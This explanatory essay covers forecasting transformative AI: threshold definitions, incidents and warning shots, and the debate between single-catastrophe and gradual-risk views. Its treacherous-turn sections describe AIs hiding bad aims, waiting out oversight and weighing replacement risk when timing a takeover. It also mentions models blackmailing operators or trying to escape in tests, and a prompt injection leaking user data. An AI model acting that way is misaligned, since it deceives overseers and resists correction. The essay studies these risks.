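# Intermediate Steps and the Final Threshold in Forecasting Transformative AI

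## What the intermediate steps and the endpoint are

Forecasting transformative AI means estimating whether and when artificial intelligence will change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and how that change will turn out. Most forecasts concern an endpoint, which is the final threshold the forecaster cares about. It may be transformative AI itself, superintelligence, or a catastrophe that either might cause. The worst outcome in this literature is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. The intermediate steps are what happens before the endpoint, as AI systems pass new tests of ability, companies and governments put them to use, and some of them fail or misbehave. Researchers disagree about how much attention these steps deserve, partly because they use the words for the endpoints differently.

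### Three thresholds

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends only on effects, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. Karnofsky gave three ways to meet it. AI might do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that drives the transition. It might do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or wages in 2016, at about the cost of human labour. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transition directly.

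The threshold is higher than the everyday use of "transformative" suggests. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that most people who encountered the definition misread it, and he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history to show the scale. On those measures, the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes caused by the Black Death or the two world wars. Other writers set a lower threshold. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes three levels, all of which involve practically irreversible change. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI changes most of life, as electricity did. Only the top level, "radically transformative" AI, corresponds to Karnofsky's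 definition.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a threshold of ability, roughly the point at which AI matches an ordinary human across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ considerably. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine prominent definitions and then proposed their own scale, on which "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI is reached only when systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require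 the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score systems on ten equally weighted abilities taken from psychologists' tests of people.

The same system can therefore count as AGI under one definition and not under another. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models such as GPT-4 already qualified because they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27 percent under their definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) attributes negative verdicts like this to the requirement that a system match humans across the whole range of their abilities, which the models of 2024 and 2025 failed because their abilities were jagged, with strong knowledge but a very weak ability to store new memories.

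Superintelligence is a more distant threshold, at which AI far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly from Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar. It requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The report chose that date partly to prevent the experts from building a superintelligence of their own.

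The world may not cross these thresholds together or in order. One of Karnofsky's examples is AI that speeds up a few important sciences but remains poor at much else, which would be transformative without being AGI. AGI could also exist without being transformative. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it, because law, custom and safety worries can keep a capable system out of the workplace. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion.

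Experts have expected AI to reach such thresholds many years apart. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They counted AI as transformative once it could replace humans in at least half of economically useful work. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could do 50 percent of paid human tasks within 10 years, 90 percent within 25 and 99 percent within 50. These dates are now outdated, and faster progress may have narrowed the gaps too. Question wording may also account for part of any such gap. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which the median was 45 years for "high-level machine intelligence" and 120 years for AI that outperforms humans at all jobs, although the surveyors had meant the two questions to be logically equivalent.

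The point of no return, after which the outcome can no longer change, matters as much as any of these dates, and it may pass unnoticed. Muehlhauser suggests in a footnote that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, though most of it was still to come. If AI follows the same pattern, a forecast of when society will look transformed could be accurate and still come too late to help anyone.

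### Milestones, deployments and incidents

Intermediate steps come in three kinds. One kind is a capability milestone, which is something an AI system has been shown to do. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026, including the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line codebase, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Researchers also track milestones on a continuous scale, such as the task horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

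A deployment is the use of a system in the world, and it need not follow a new milestone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of surveillance, where wider use of existing AI could permanently change policing and the power of states.

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operators authorised. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives a simple example in which an attacker inserts an instruction into the text an AI agent reads (a prompt injection), and this leads the agent to send a user's private information to a third party.

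Official definitions of "incident" vary, which affects what anyone can learn from the records. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts only actual harm as an incident in *Name it to tame it* and calls potential harm a "hazard". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that the EU's AI Act also covers only realised harm, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public repository, accepts near harms. California's SB 53 falls in between. Most of its categories require death, injury or other harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer whose model did that without hurting anyone would have to report it in California within 15 days, but the EU definition, read literally, would not count it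 as a serious incident.

Those events that have so far been harmless are the most important evidence for an argument about early signs. A precursor is an event that would have become a serious accident if further safeguards had failed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a similar term, "near-miss", as an unplanned event that causes no loss but could have done so under different conditions. Other high-risk industries record near misses systematically. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI, so a count of recorded AI incidents probably leaves out many precursors.

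A warning shot is an incident that points to a larger danger still to come, whether or not anyone responds to it. Some earlier usage is narrower. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by raising concern about future catastrophes. Under that definition, a disaster that everyone ignored isn't a warning shot, and every warning shot reduces existential risk by definition. A definition should leave open whether such events reduce the risk, because that is a factual question.

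### Three claims inside one argument

The argument for looking at intermediate steps contains three claims that are usually presented together, though each could be true while the others are false.

Some writers claim that discussion of the endpoint crowds out the steps before it. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog essay from the time when GPT-4 was current, complains that discussions of superintelligence dwell on systems that stand to humans as humans stand to mice. The essay argues for focusing on the period when AI only just begins to outdo people, because that period sets the deadline for learning to manage such systems safely. It is also when people would get practice and meet "wake-up calls", failures bad enough to prompt action but, with luck, not beyond recovery. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly call AI with effects on the scale of electricity a neglected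 topic. Neither work counts papers, budgets or hours, so the claim rests more on the judgment of people in the field than on measurement. There is some evidence against it, since Morris and colleagues work at one of the leading AI laboratories and one of the six principles in their framework is to focus on the path to AGI and not on a single endpoint.

A separate, causal claim is that the steps change the probability of later outcomes. Here Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone borrow the idea of lock-in from economic history. The QWERTY keyboard layout goes back to an 1878 typewriter patent. Many people think it is a poor layout, but so much now depends on it that it is very hard to replace. In their history, steam power opened the way to the industrial revolution, while nuclear weapons transformed war but did not, at least directly, lead to more broadly transformative technologies. The causal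 claim therefore has to be made for particular steps rather than for every large one.

The remaining claim is that a trajectory is hard to recognise from its early signals. Genewein and colleagues explain one reason. AI speeds research up, while the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down, and both effects compound. The long-run outcome depends on the difference between the two rates, which is hard to measure near the start. As an invented example, suppose the net effect on the pace of research in some field is either plus 2 percent or minus 2 percent a year. After one year the two cases are about 4 percent apart, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. After fifty years the pace in one case is about 2.7 times what it was, and in the other a little over a third. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also allow that a sudden technical advance could bring radical change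 without any smaller changes first, in which case there may be no early signals.

The claims about causes and about knowledge are in tension, though they do not contradict each other. A typewriter patent can fix the world's keyboard layout for more than a century even if nobody in 1878 can tell that it will. The tension matters for practical advice, because watching the steps to see where AI is heading requires signals that people can read. Managing the steps to alter where AI ends up can work without good forecasts, but it still requires some knowledge, since someone who cannot tell what direction a step moves AI in does not know whether to encourage it. Someone who accepts both claims in full strength is left with the fairly modest policies of keeping records and avoiding what nobody can undo.

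### What an event reveals and what it causes

Arguments about early signals concern conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B.

Suppose, for example, that 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 90 percent of the sick and, wrongly, for 10 percent of the healthy. The test will flag 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has a 9 in 108 chance of being sick, or about 8 percent. Many people guess about 90 percent because they confuse the probability of a positive result given disease with the probability of disease given a positive result.

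The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here that is 90 percent over 10 percent, or 9. Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so 1 to 99 becomes 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is the same 8 percent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

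An AI incident is evidence of a coming catastrophe only to the extent that it was more probable in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that was not, however alarming it looks. If agents leak private data in nearly any world where companies deploy enough of them, one more leak has a likelihood ratio near 1, even if it seriously harms its victims. The absence of a warning shot by some date is mildly reassuring if dangerous worlds would usually have produced one by then, but it is almost no evidence if they often produce none.

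An AI incident can both reveal something about the world and change it, unlike the blood test in the medical example, which reveals a disease without changing it. The incident's evidential effect is what it reveals, for instance that safeguards are weaker than people thought. Its causal effect is what it changes, for instance by prompting new rules or getting people used to failure. One effect can make the endpoint more likely while the other makes it less likely, and a conditional probability alone doesn't separate them.

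As another example with invented numbers, suppose the world is equally likely to be fragile or sturdy. If nobody reacts to incidents, catastrophe follows in 20 percent of fragile worlds and 2 percent of sturdy ones. A serious incident happens in 80 percent of fragile worlds and 20 percent of sturdy ones, so its likelihood ratio is 4. After an incident, the probability that the world is fragile is 80 percent, and the risk of catastrophe is 16.4 percent if nobody reacts. If governments react and cut that risk by a quarter, it falls to 12.3 percent. A forecaster who expected all of this would have put the overall risk at about 9 percent beforehand. Her forecast therefore rises after the incident, even though the incident has made the world safer than it would have been without it. Someone who looked only at her forecasts would wrongly conclude that the incident had done harm.

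### The positions and the disputes

People take three positions on these claims. The first is that the endpoint is worth watching, because what happens there may matter more than everything before it. The second is that small steps decide the outcome, partly through accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms build up and interact. This differs from decisive risk, which comes from one overwhelming event. The third is that there is no decisive threshold to watch.

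Five questions divide them:

- Can anyone recognise a trajectory from its early signals?
- What can small accidents say about large ones?
- How much would near-term events change forecasters' minds? Here the useful measure is value of information, the amount by which learning one answer should be expected to shift a forecast on another question.
- Does an incident raise or lower the later risk?
- How do institutions respond when incidents happen, as they did in 2026?

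Each is a candidate crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on the larger one.

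## The case for watching the endpoint

People who favor watching the endpoint think that the largest possible loss would occur there and that little of what happens earlier will prepare anyone for it. Their four arguments make quite different assumptions about how fast AI will progress.

### Expected loss

In the argument from stakes, risk is an expected value, the probability of an event multiplied by how bad it would be. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives the example of a language model with a 1 percent chance of giving wrong medical advice. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

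The same multiplication, with invented numbers, shows how the worst outcome can account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an AI-assisted attack kills a million people, and a 0.1 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected toll is 500,000 deaths from the attack and 8 million from extinction. The toll from extinction is 16 times as high, although the attack is 500 times as likely. The two would be equal only if the chance of extinction fell to 1 in 16,000.

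The difference grows for anyone who counts future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known modern case for watching the endpoint in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a review also titled *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) summarises Bostrom's argument that if a disaster kills 99 percent of humanity, the remaining 1 percent have a decent chance of recovering and going on to great things, but if it kills everyone, that future is gone. In a world of 8 billion, the last 1 percent is only 80 million people. But if they would have recovered and had 100 billion descendants, killing them too would lose more than twelve times as many lives as killing the first 99 percent.

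This argument holds whether progress takes a decade or a century, since extinction would be equally bad either way, but it depends on a small probability that nobody can measure. Goertzel complains that writers on the subject often show that a terrible outcome is possible and then discuss it as if they had shown it was likely.

A more serious problem is that expected loss shows where the harm lies but not where to look to prevent it. If the best way to lower the chance of extinction is to handle small failures well, the same arithmetic is a reason to study small failures. The stakes are a reason to watch the endpoint rather than the steps only if the steps have little influence on the endpoint or reveal little about it. The other three arguments are meant to show this.

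### A single decisive event

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, wrote in 2020 that by "catastrophe" he means a single decisive event, not a combination of events that are bad in sum. In the passage Kasirzadeh quotes, he says a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", the point at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh derives from this the hypothesis that the existential risk from superintelligence lies in abrupt, large-scale events.

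Ord's remark partly reflects his choice of words. Any path to permanent ruin includes a point of no return, whether a society dies in a day or decays over a century. The word "abrupt" is Kasirzadeh's, and it matters here because a slow decline gives no reason to watch for one event.

Bostrom's book does offer a mechanism that would produce such an event. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, sets it out in three premises:

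- The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a technological lead large enough for it to dominate the world.
- Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be benevolent. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
- Many different final goals require the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.

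The usual illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, then use the matter in their bodies for more paperclips. If the premises hold, the outcome depends entirely on the aims of one system, and the record of weaker systems before it matters only if it helped someone get those aims right.

Goertzel mainly objects to how people use the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what is possible in principle. He thinks that because people will build, teach and interact with an AI, it is much less likely to be indifferent to humans than one picked at random from all possible minds.

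The first premise depends on speed. A developer with a six-month lead can't dominate anyone if AI improves slowly, because rivals and governments have time to respond. They may not have time if AI improves a thousandfold in those six months. So the case for a decisive event, as a claim about AI and not about the meaning of "catastrophe", rests largely on the idea that progress will accelerate sharply near the end.

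### Progress that feeds on itself

Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, traces the idea of superintelligence to a warning by Alan Turing in 1951 and to the "ultraintelligent machine" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can. Those machines would then design even better ones, in a process known as the intelligence explosion. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of expert opinion by Müller and Bostrom, describes the same process but starts it earlier, with an AI at roughly the human level.

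Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the idea with numbers in a 1996 essay that Goertzel quotes. Computing speed at the time doubled about every two years. Suppose AIs take over the research, and each doubling still takes two years of work as the AIs experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years.

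The result depends only on r, the ratio of each doubling's length to the length of the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, all the doublings together take 2/(1 − r) years when r is below 1. When r is 1 or more, the total is infinite and no explosion happens. The table gives the time for a 32-fold improvement (five doublings) and then for another 32-fold improvement.

| r | First five doublings | Next five doublings |
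| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.9 years | 44 days |
| 0.9 | 8.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 1.1 | 12.2 years | 19.7 years |

In the top row, someone who had studied AI closely for almost four years would have about six weeks to observe the systems that most resembled the endpoint. Bostrom's "fast takeoff" is even shorter, lasting minutes, hours or days. "Nobody even notices anything unusual before the game is already lost", he writes. The other two rows leave plenty of time to learn from one step before the next.

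Yudkowsky assumed the top row, setting r at one half. He supposed that each doubling needs the same amount of thinking as the last and that research needs nothing except thinking, so no one has to wait for a chip factory or an experiment. His essay put the singularity in 2021, and he has since repudiated parts of it. The real value of r depends on how much AI speeds up research and how much harder the remaining problems get, two opposing effects that Genewein and colleagues describe. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way, which makes its rate of growth hard to estimate.

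Bostrom also expected a slower transition than the one in his most dramatic scenario. According to Goertzel, he thought the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would more likely last years than decades. A gap of several years leaves time for incidents and some response to them.

### Failures that teach little

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, make an argument that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people learn from an accident only when they already understand the machine fairly well.

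Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Apollo 1. In January 1967, a cabin fire killed all three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. The engineers understood every component and could trace the probable cause to a silver-plated copper wire. A door had worn away the wire's insulation, and the wire ran near a cooling line prone to leaks. Pure oxygen and flammable materials fed the fire. The crew had to vent the cabin before they could open the hatch, and the vent controls were behind the flames. This diagnosis was specific enough for NASA to redesign the spacecraft, which by Yudkowsky and Soares's count then worked on 15 of the next 16 missions. They describe aviation the same way, where American investigators examine every crash in such detail that regulators can keep fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours.

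AI developers can't do the equivalent, on this account, because AIs are "grown and not crafted". Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system behaves well enough, and nobody designs the parts. When a model misbehaves, the developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the underlying fault. Yudkowsky and Soares cite sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after highly publicised cases in which it had led to psychosis and suicide. They compare the developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was the cause.

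Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI disaster clear enough to alarm everyone would almost have to come from a fairly weak system, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake and leave people time to switch it off. The public could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist got past a model's safeguards and used it to make a bioweapon, the AI companies might reply that the model was too stupid to notice the trick and that the remedy is a smarter model. They also point out that harm need not grow in proportion to ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay that there would be no fire alarm for advanced AI, and he and Soares also doubt that people would respond well to a shock.

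The contrast with Apollo 1 is strongest when the fault lies inside the model. Many AI incidents also have outside causes, such as an operator giving an agent access to files it didn't need, and investigators can find and fix those much as NASA did. But removing that access would not explain why the model misused it, which is the most important question for a stronger model.

This argument can hold even if AI progresses slowly, as long as understanding of it progresses more slowly still. If researchers learned to diagnose models thoroughly while the models were weak, the comparison with alchemy would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares accept something close to this. They imagine a world with tight monitoring and a serious international effort, where people learn from an AI's near escape, but they don't think the present world is anything like that.

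### The treacherous turn

Evidence from weak systems could be actively misleading as well as uninformative. Bostrom described how in a passage of his book that appears online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. His scenario begins with small incidents, in which a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgment by the AIs, so engineers build smarter ones, which make fewer errors. After years of this, people conclude from good data that smarter AIs are safer. A research group then tests a far more general AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. The AI behaves better as it grows more intelligent, so the group releases it, and disaster follows.

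Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. An AI with bad aims has a reason to act this way if it understands its situation, because its developers would shut it down or retrain it if they discovered its aims.

Whether such an AI would wait depends partly on how likely its developer is to replace it. Suppose that it values a successful takeover at 1 and a failure at 0, and that an attempt has a 30 percent chance of success today and a 90 percent chance next year. If there is a 20 percent chance that the developer replaces it before then, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is more than 0.3, so it waits and behaves well. If the chance of replacement is 80 percent, waiting is worth only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so it tries now and will probably fail where people can see it.

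Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might let its developers shut it down if it expects them to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in some reassuring way, so that an inquiry like the one after Apollo 1 would teach the engineers a false lesson and lead them to trust the next system more. The AI also need not deceive anyone at the start. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it might honestly give good advice and earn money for years, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

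The treacherous turn is a reply to people who say developers can simply test an AI before they release it. Suppose one system in ten has bad aims and safe systems pass a safety test 99 percent of the time. If bad systems are clumsy and pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the probability of bad aims from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If bad systems are capable enough to pass as often as safe ones, a pass leaves the probability at 10 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so more tests of the same kind don't help.

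Danaher, who is broadly sympathetic to Bostrom, thinks this reply has serious drawbacks. He compares it to sceptical theism, the view that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Both positions reject an ordinary inference from how things seem to how they are. If good behaviour can never count as evidence that an AI is safe, it is hard to say what could. Danaher allows that this might either show that the position is absurd or be one more reason to fear AI. The calculation above suggests a less drastic reading, in which tests provide some evidence about weak systems but less as systems become stronger.

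Experiments have so far reproduced only parts of the treacherous turn. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows a line of toy models that began with a 2016 blog post by Stuart Armstrong. One of its predecessors, *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn*, acknowledges that its agent behaved correctly while the supervisor was a threat but neither modelled the supervisor nor concealed any intention. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that current systems already have the building blocks: the abilities to deceive, to understand their own circumstances and to plan. Having these abilities is still some way short of using them together over a long period.

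### Whether weaker systems would fail first

Goertzel grants that nobody can rule out the treacherous turn but sees no reason to think it especially likely. In 2016 he argued that an AI with limited resources would find it easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because lies quickly become hard to maintain. If so, an early AI with bad values would reveal them before it became able to hide them, which other writers call a "sordid stumble".

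Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, reaches a similar conclusion from the order in which abilities emerge during training. Wheaton expects a model to understand the goal its developers intend before it acquires long-term goals of its own or realizes it is in training. It would therefore have no hidden plan to protect while the developers shape its goals. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the EA Forum, adds that current systems are very strong in some areas and weak in others, so one might overestimate its abilities and fail visibly.

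In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) built a risk model around the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel. They found that the estimated risk of catastrophe could change greatly depending on whose judgments they used, but the model can't establish which of the two is right.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues, in the comments on a post about AI takeoff, that gradual growth in abilities does not guarantee early failures that would serve as a warning. He separates three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one is yet able to take over. All three could grow smoothly. But if the last two come first, an AI will not attempt a takeover until it is likely to succeed, and the first attempt anyone sees will be the one that works. Kokotajlo compares this to a mutiny, in which the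 crew keep quiet until they are strong enough to take the ship. Fast progress makes a warning less likely still, because it shortens the time in which an AI has bad aims but can't yet hide them.

In his post *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger predicts that the first advanced AIs will be very similar. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so its developer will deploy many copies. Competitors will buy access or copy the method that worked, because a failed training run is too expensive to risk. Early systems will also help build later ones and may pass on their aims. Hubinger concludes that nearly all of these AIs will be aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims their developers intended, or nearly all will be misaligned to about the same degree. If they are misaligned and deceptive, they could wait and then all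 act at once, with no earlier failure to reveal the misalignment.

An AI at risk of being replaced has a reason to act early, but if its successor would have the same goals, it loses almost nothing by being replaced. Waiting is then worth the full 0.9, however likely replacement is.

One commenter doubted both the premise and the conclusion. Developers adapt similar systems to different tasks with further training, which may give them different aims, and humans are built very much alike yet often fail to cooperate. A warning could also come from an AI too incompetent to hide what it is doing, from one caught trying a deceptive plan, or from researchers demonstrating the problem themselves. Hubinger agreed that similarity makes little difference to what researchers find in the laboratory, but he was reluctant to call a laboratory finding a warning shot, because it involves no harm from a deployed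 system.

The two sides were closer than they sounded. When asked for numbers, the commenter gave a 60 percent chance of a deception that does major damage and makes huge news, and a 20 percent chance of an AI that tries to take over the world and fails, assuming gradual progress and no solution in time. So even this critic of Hubinger's argument thought the failure most like the endpoint would probably not come first, and the real disagreement was about lesser failures. Some lesser failures have already happened in laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares list models that tried to blackmail their operators or escape from their servers, which is hard to reconcile with a strict prediction of no visible failures before the turn. However, the models did this only in contrived tests and only a small fraction of the time, and a model that gets caught is weak evidence of how a more capable one would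 behave.

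## The case that small steps decide the outcome

Small steps could decide how AI turns out in two ways. The first is accumulation, in which lesser harms add up until society collapses, even if no one ever builds a superintelligence. The second is path dependence, in which early choices set the conditions under which more powerful AI later arrives. Someone who believes only in path dependence still expects the stakes to be highest when superintelligence arrives, but thinks people will have settled much of the outcome by then.

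### How lesser harms could add up

Kasirzadeh gives the fullest account of accumulation, which she contrasts with Ord's idea of a single decisive event. Under her "accumulative hypothesis", smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient until a triggering event, which may be modest, causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor, and the final moment to a glass shattering under rising pressure.

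Her method is systems analysis, which researchers have also used to study financial crashes and climate tipping points. It treats society as a set of connected parts and traces how a failure spreads between them. A small failure, such as a bug in one AI model, spreads to other systems that rely on that model. It then grows, either because each system builds on the errors of the one before it or because the effects feed back to the source and repeat the cycle. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly.

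Kasirzadeh focuses on the economy, politics and the military. In one of her feedback loops, governments use AI to watch citizens, citizens resist, governments respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken with each round.

On the decisive view, the harm comes from one superintelligence that can reach every part of society. Kasirzadeh instead attributes it to many ordinary AI systems, each affecting only the parts of society it is connected to. In her account, nobody stops the process because accumulating harms weaken society's ability to correct itself, making each new disruption harder to put right, whereas a superintelligence would overpower any check on it from the start.

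### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake documents and videos are so convincing that people no longer agree on what happened. Criminals have hijacked household devices and can use them to attack power grids. The world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.

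An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable, and the crash sets off riots. After years of disinformation, people distrust the authorities who try to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail too. Governments can't coordinate a response because each has a crisis at home, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

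The earlier harms matter here because they turn a severe but brief crisis into a collapse. But Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and an attack on three continents at once is itself close to a decisive event. The last step, from a global collapse to a permanent one, is also weak. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That explains how a collapse could reach everyone, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

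### Institutions that no longer need people

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano anticipated these ideas in *What failure looks like* (2019). He rejected the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise, and described two other ways to fail. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at getting what it can measure, at the expense of what it can't. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes and find that it had mostly discouraged people from reporting them. In the second, training produces "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, come to dominate a system and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. He called the first ending a whimper and the second a bang, so even this early account of gradual failure allowed for an abrupt end.

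*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of the slow ending that doesn't require any AI to seek power. It begins by asking why economies, states and cultures serve human interests. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company. A less visible reason, which Kulveit and colleagues think is more important, is that these institutions can't function without human labour and judgement.

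In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP and payments for labour about 60 percent, so businesses have to please people and pay them. States need taxpayers, soldiers, and officials who might refuse an order. Even dictators depend on human police. Harmful ideologies have also been limited, because those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. If AI can do the work, buy the goods, staff the police and spread the ideas, all these restraints weaken together. States that live on oil revenue show a mild version of the problem, since a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them.

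This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, or "absolute disempowerment", in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. They don't estimate the risk themselves, but they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal judgement in 2024 was that there is a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

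Governments could tax the AI companies and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only shifts the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens who live on government payments lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the government gains leverage over them. This reply is good but not conclusive, because pensioners in many democracies live largely on public money and are still a powerful group of voters. But those countries still need other people to work and fight, as every democracy so far has.

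*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes both Kasirzadeh's perfect storm and gradual disempowerment as "gradual loss of control", but the two need different responses. The power grid fails in the perfect storm, so backup power and better cyber defences would help. These measures would do nothing about gradual disempowerment, in which the grid still works and the economy may be booming, but institutions no longer need people.

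### The comparison with social media

These accounts are scenarios, but social media offers some evidence of how repeated use of a technology can change people. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) draw on this evidence in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They argue that safety work suffers from "trajectory neglect", meaning that it underestimates harms that depend on a history of use because vivid catastrophes and single bad outputs attract more attention.

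Their example is a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would approve them all. Over many sessions, though, the chatbot learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them, until the person finds it hard to consider any other.

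Research on social media has found effects of roughly this kind. People who received approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. Li and colleagues also cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others, and little or no difference for the rest, so an average can hide the harm to some people. They hypothesize that chatbots could have stronger effects, because a chatbot writes each reply for one person, hears that person's worries directly, may remember them, and gives advice about work, shopping and relationships.

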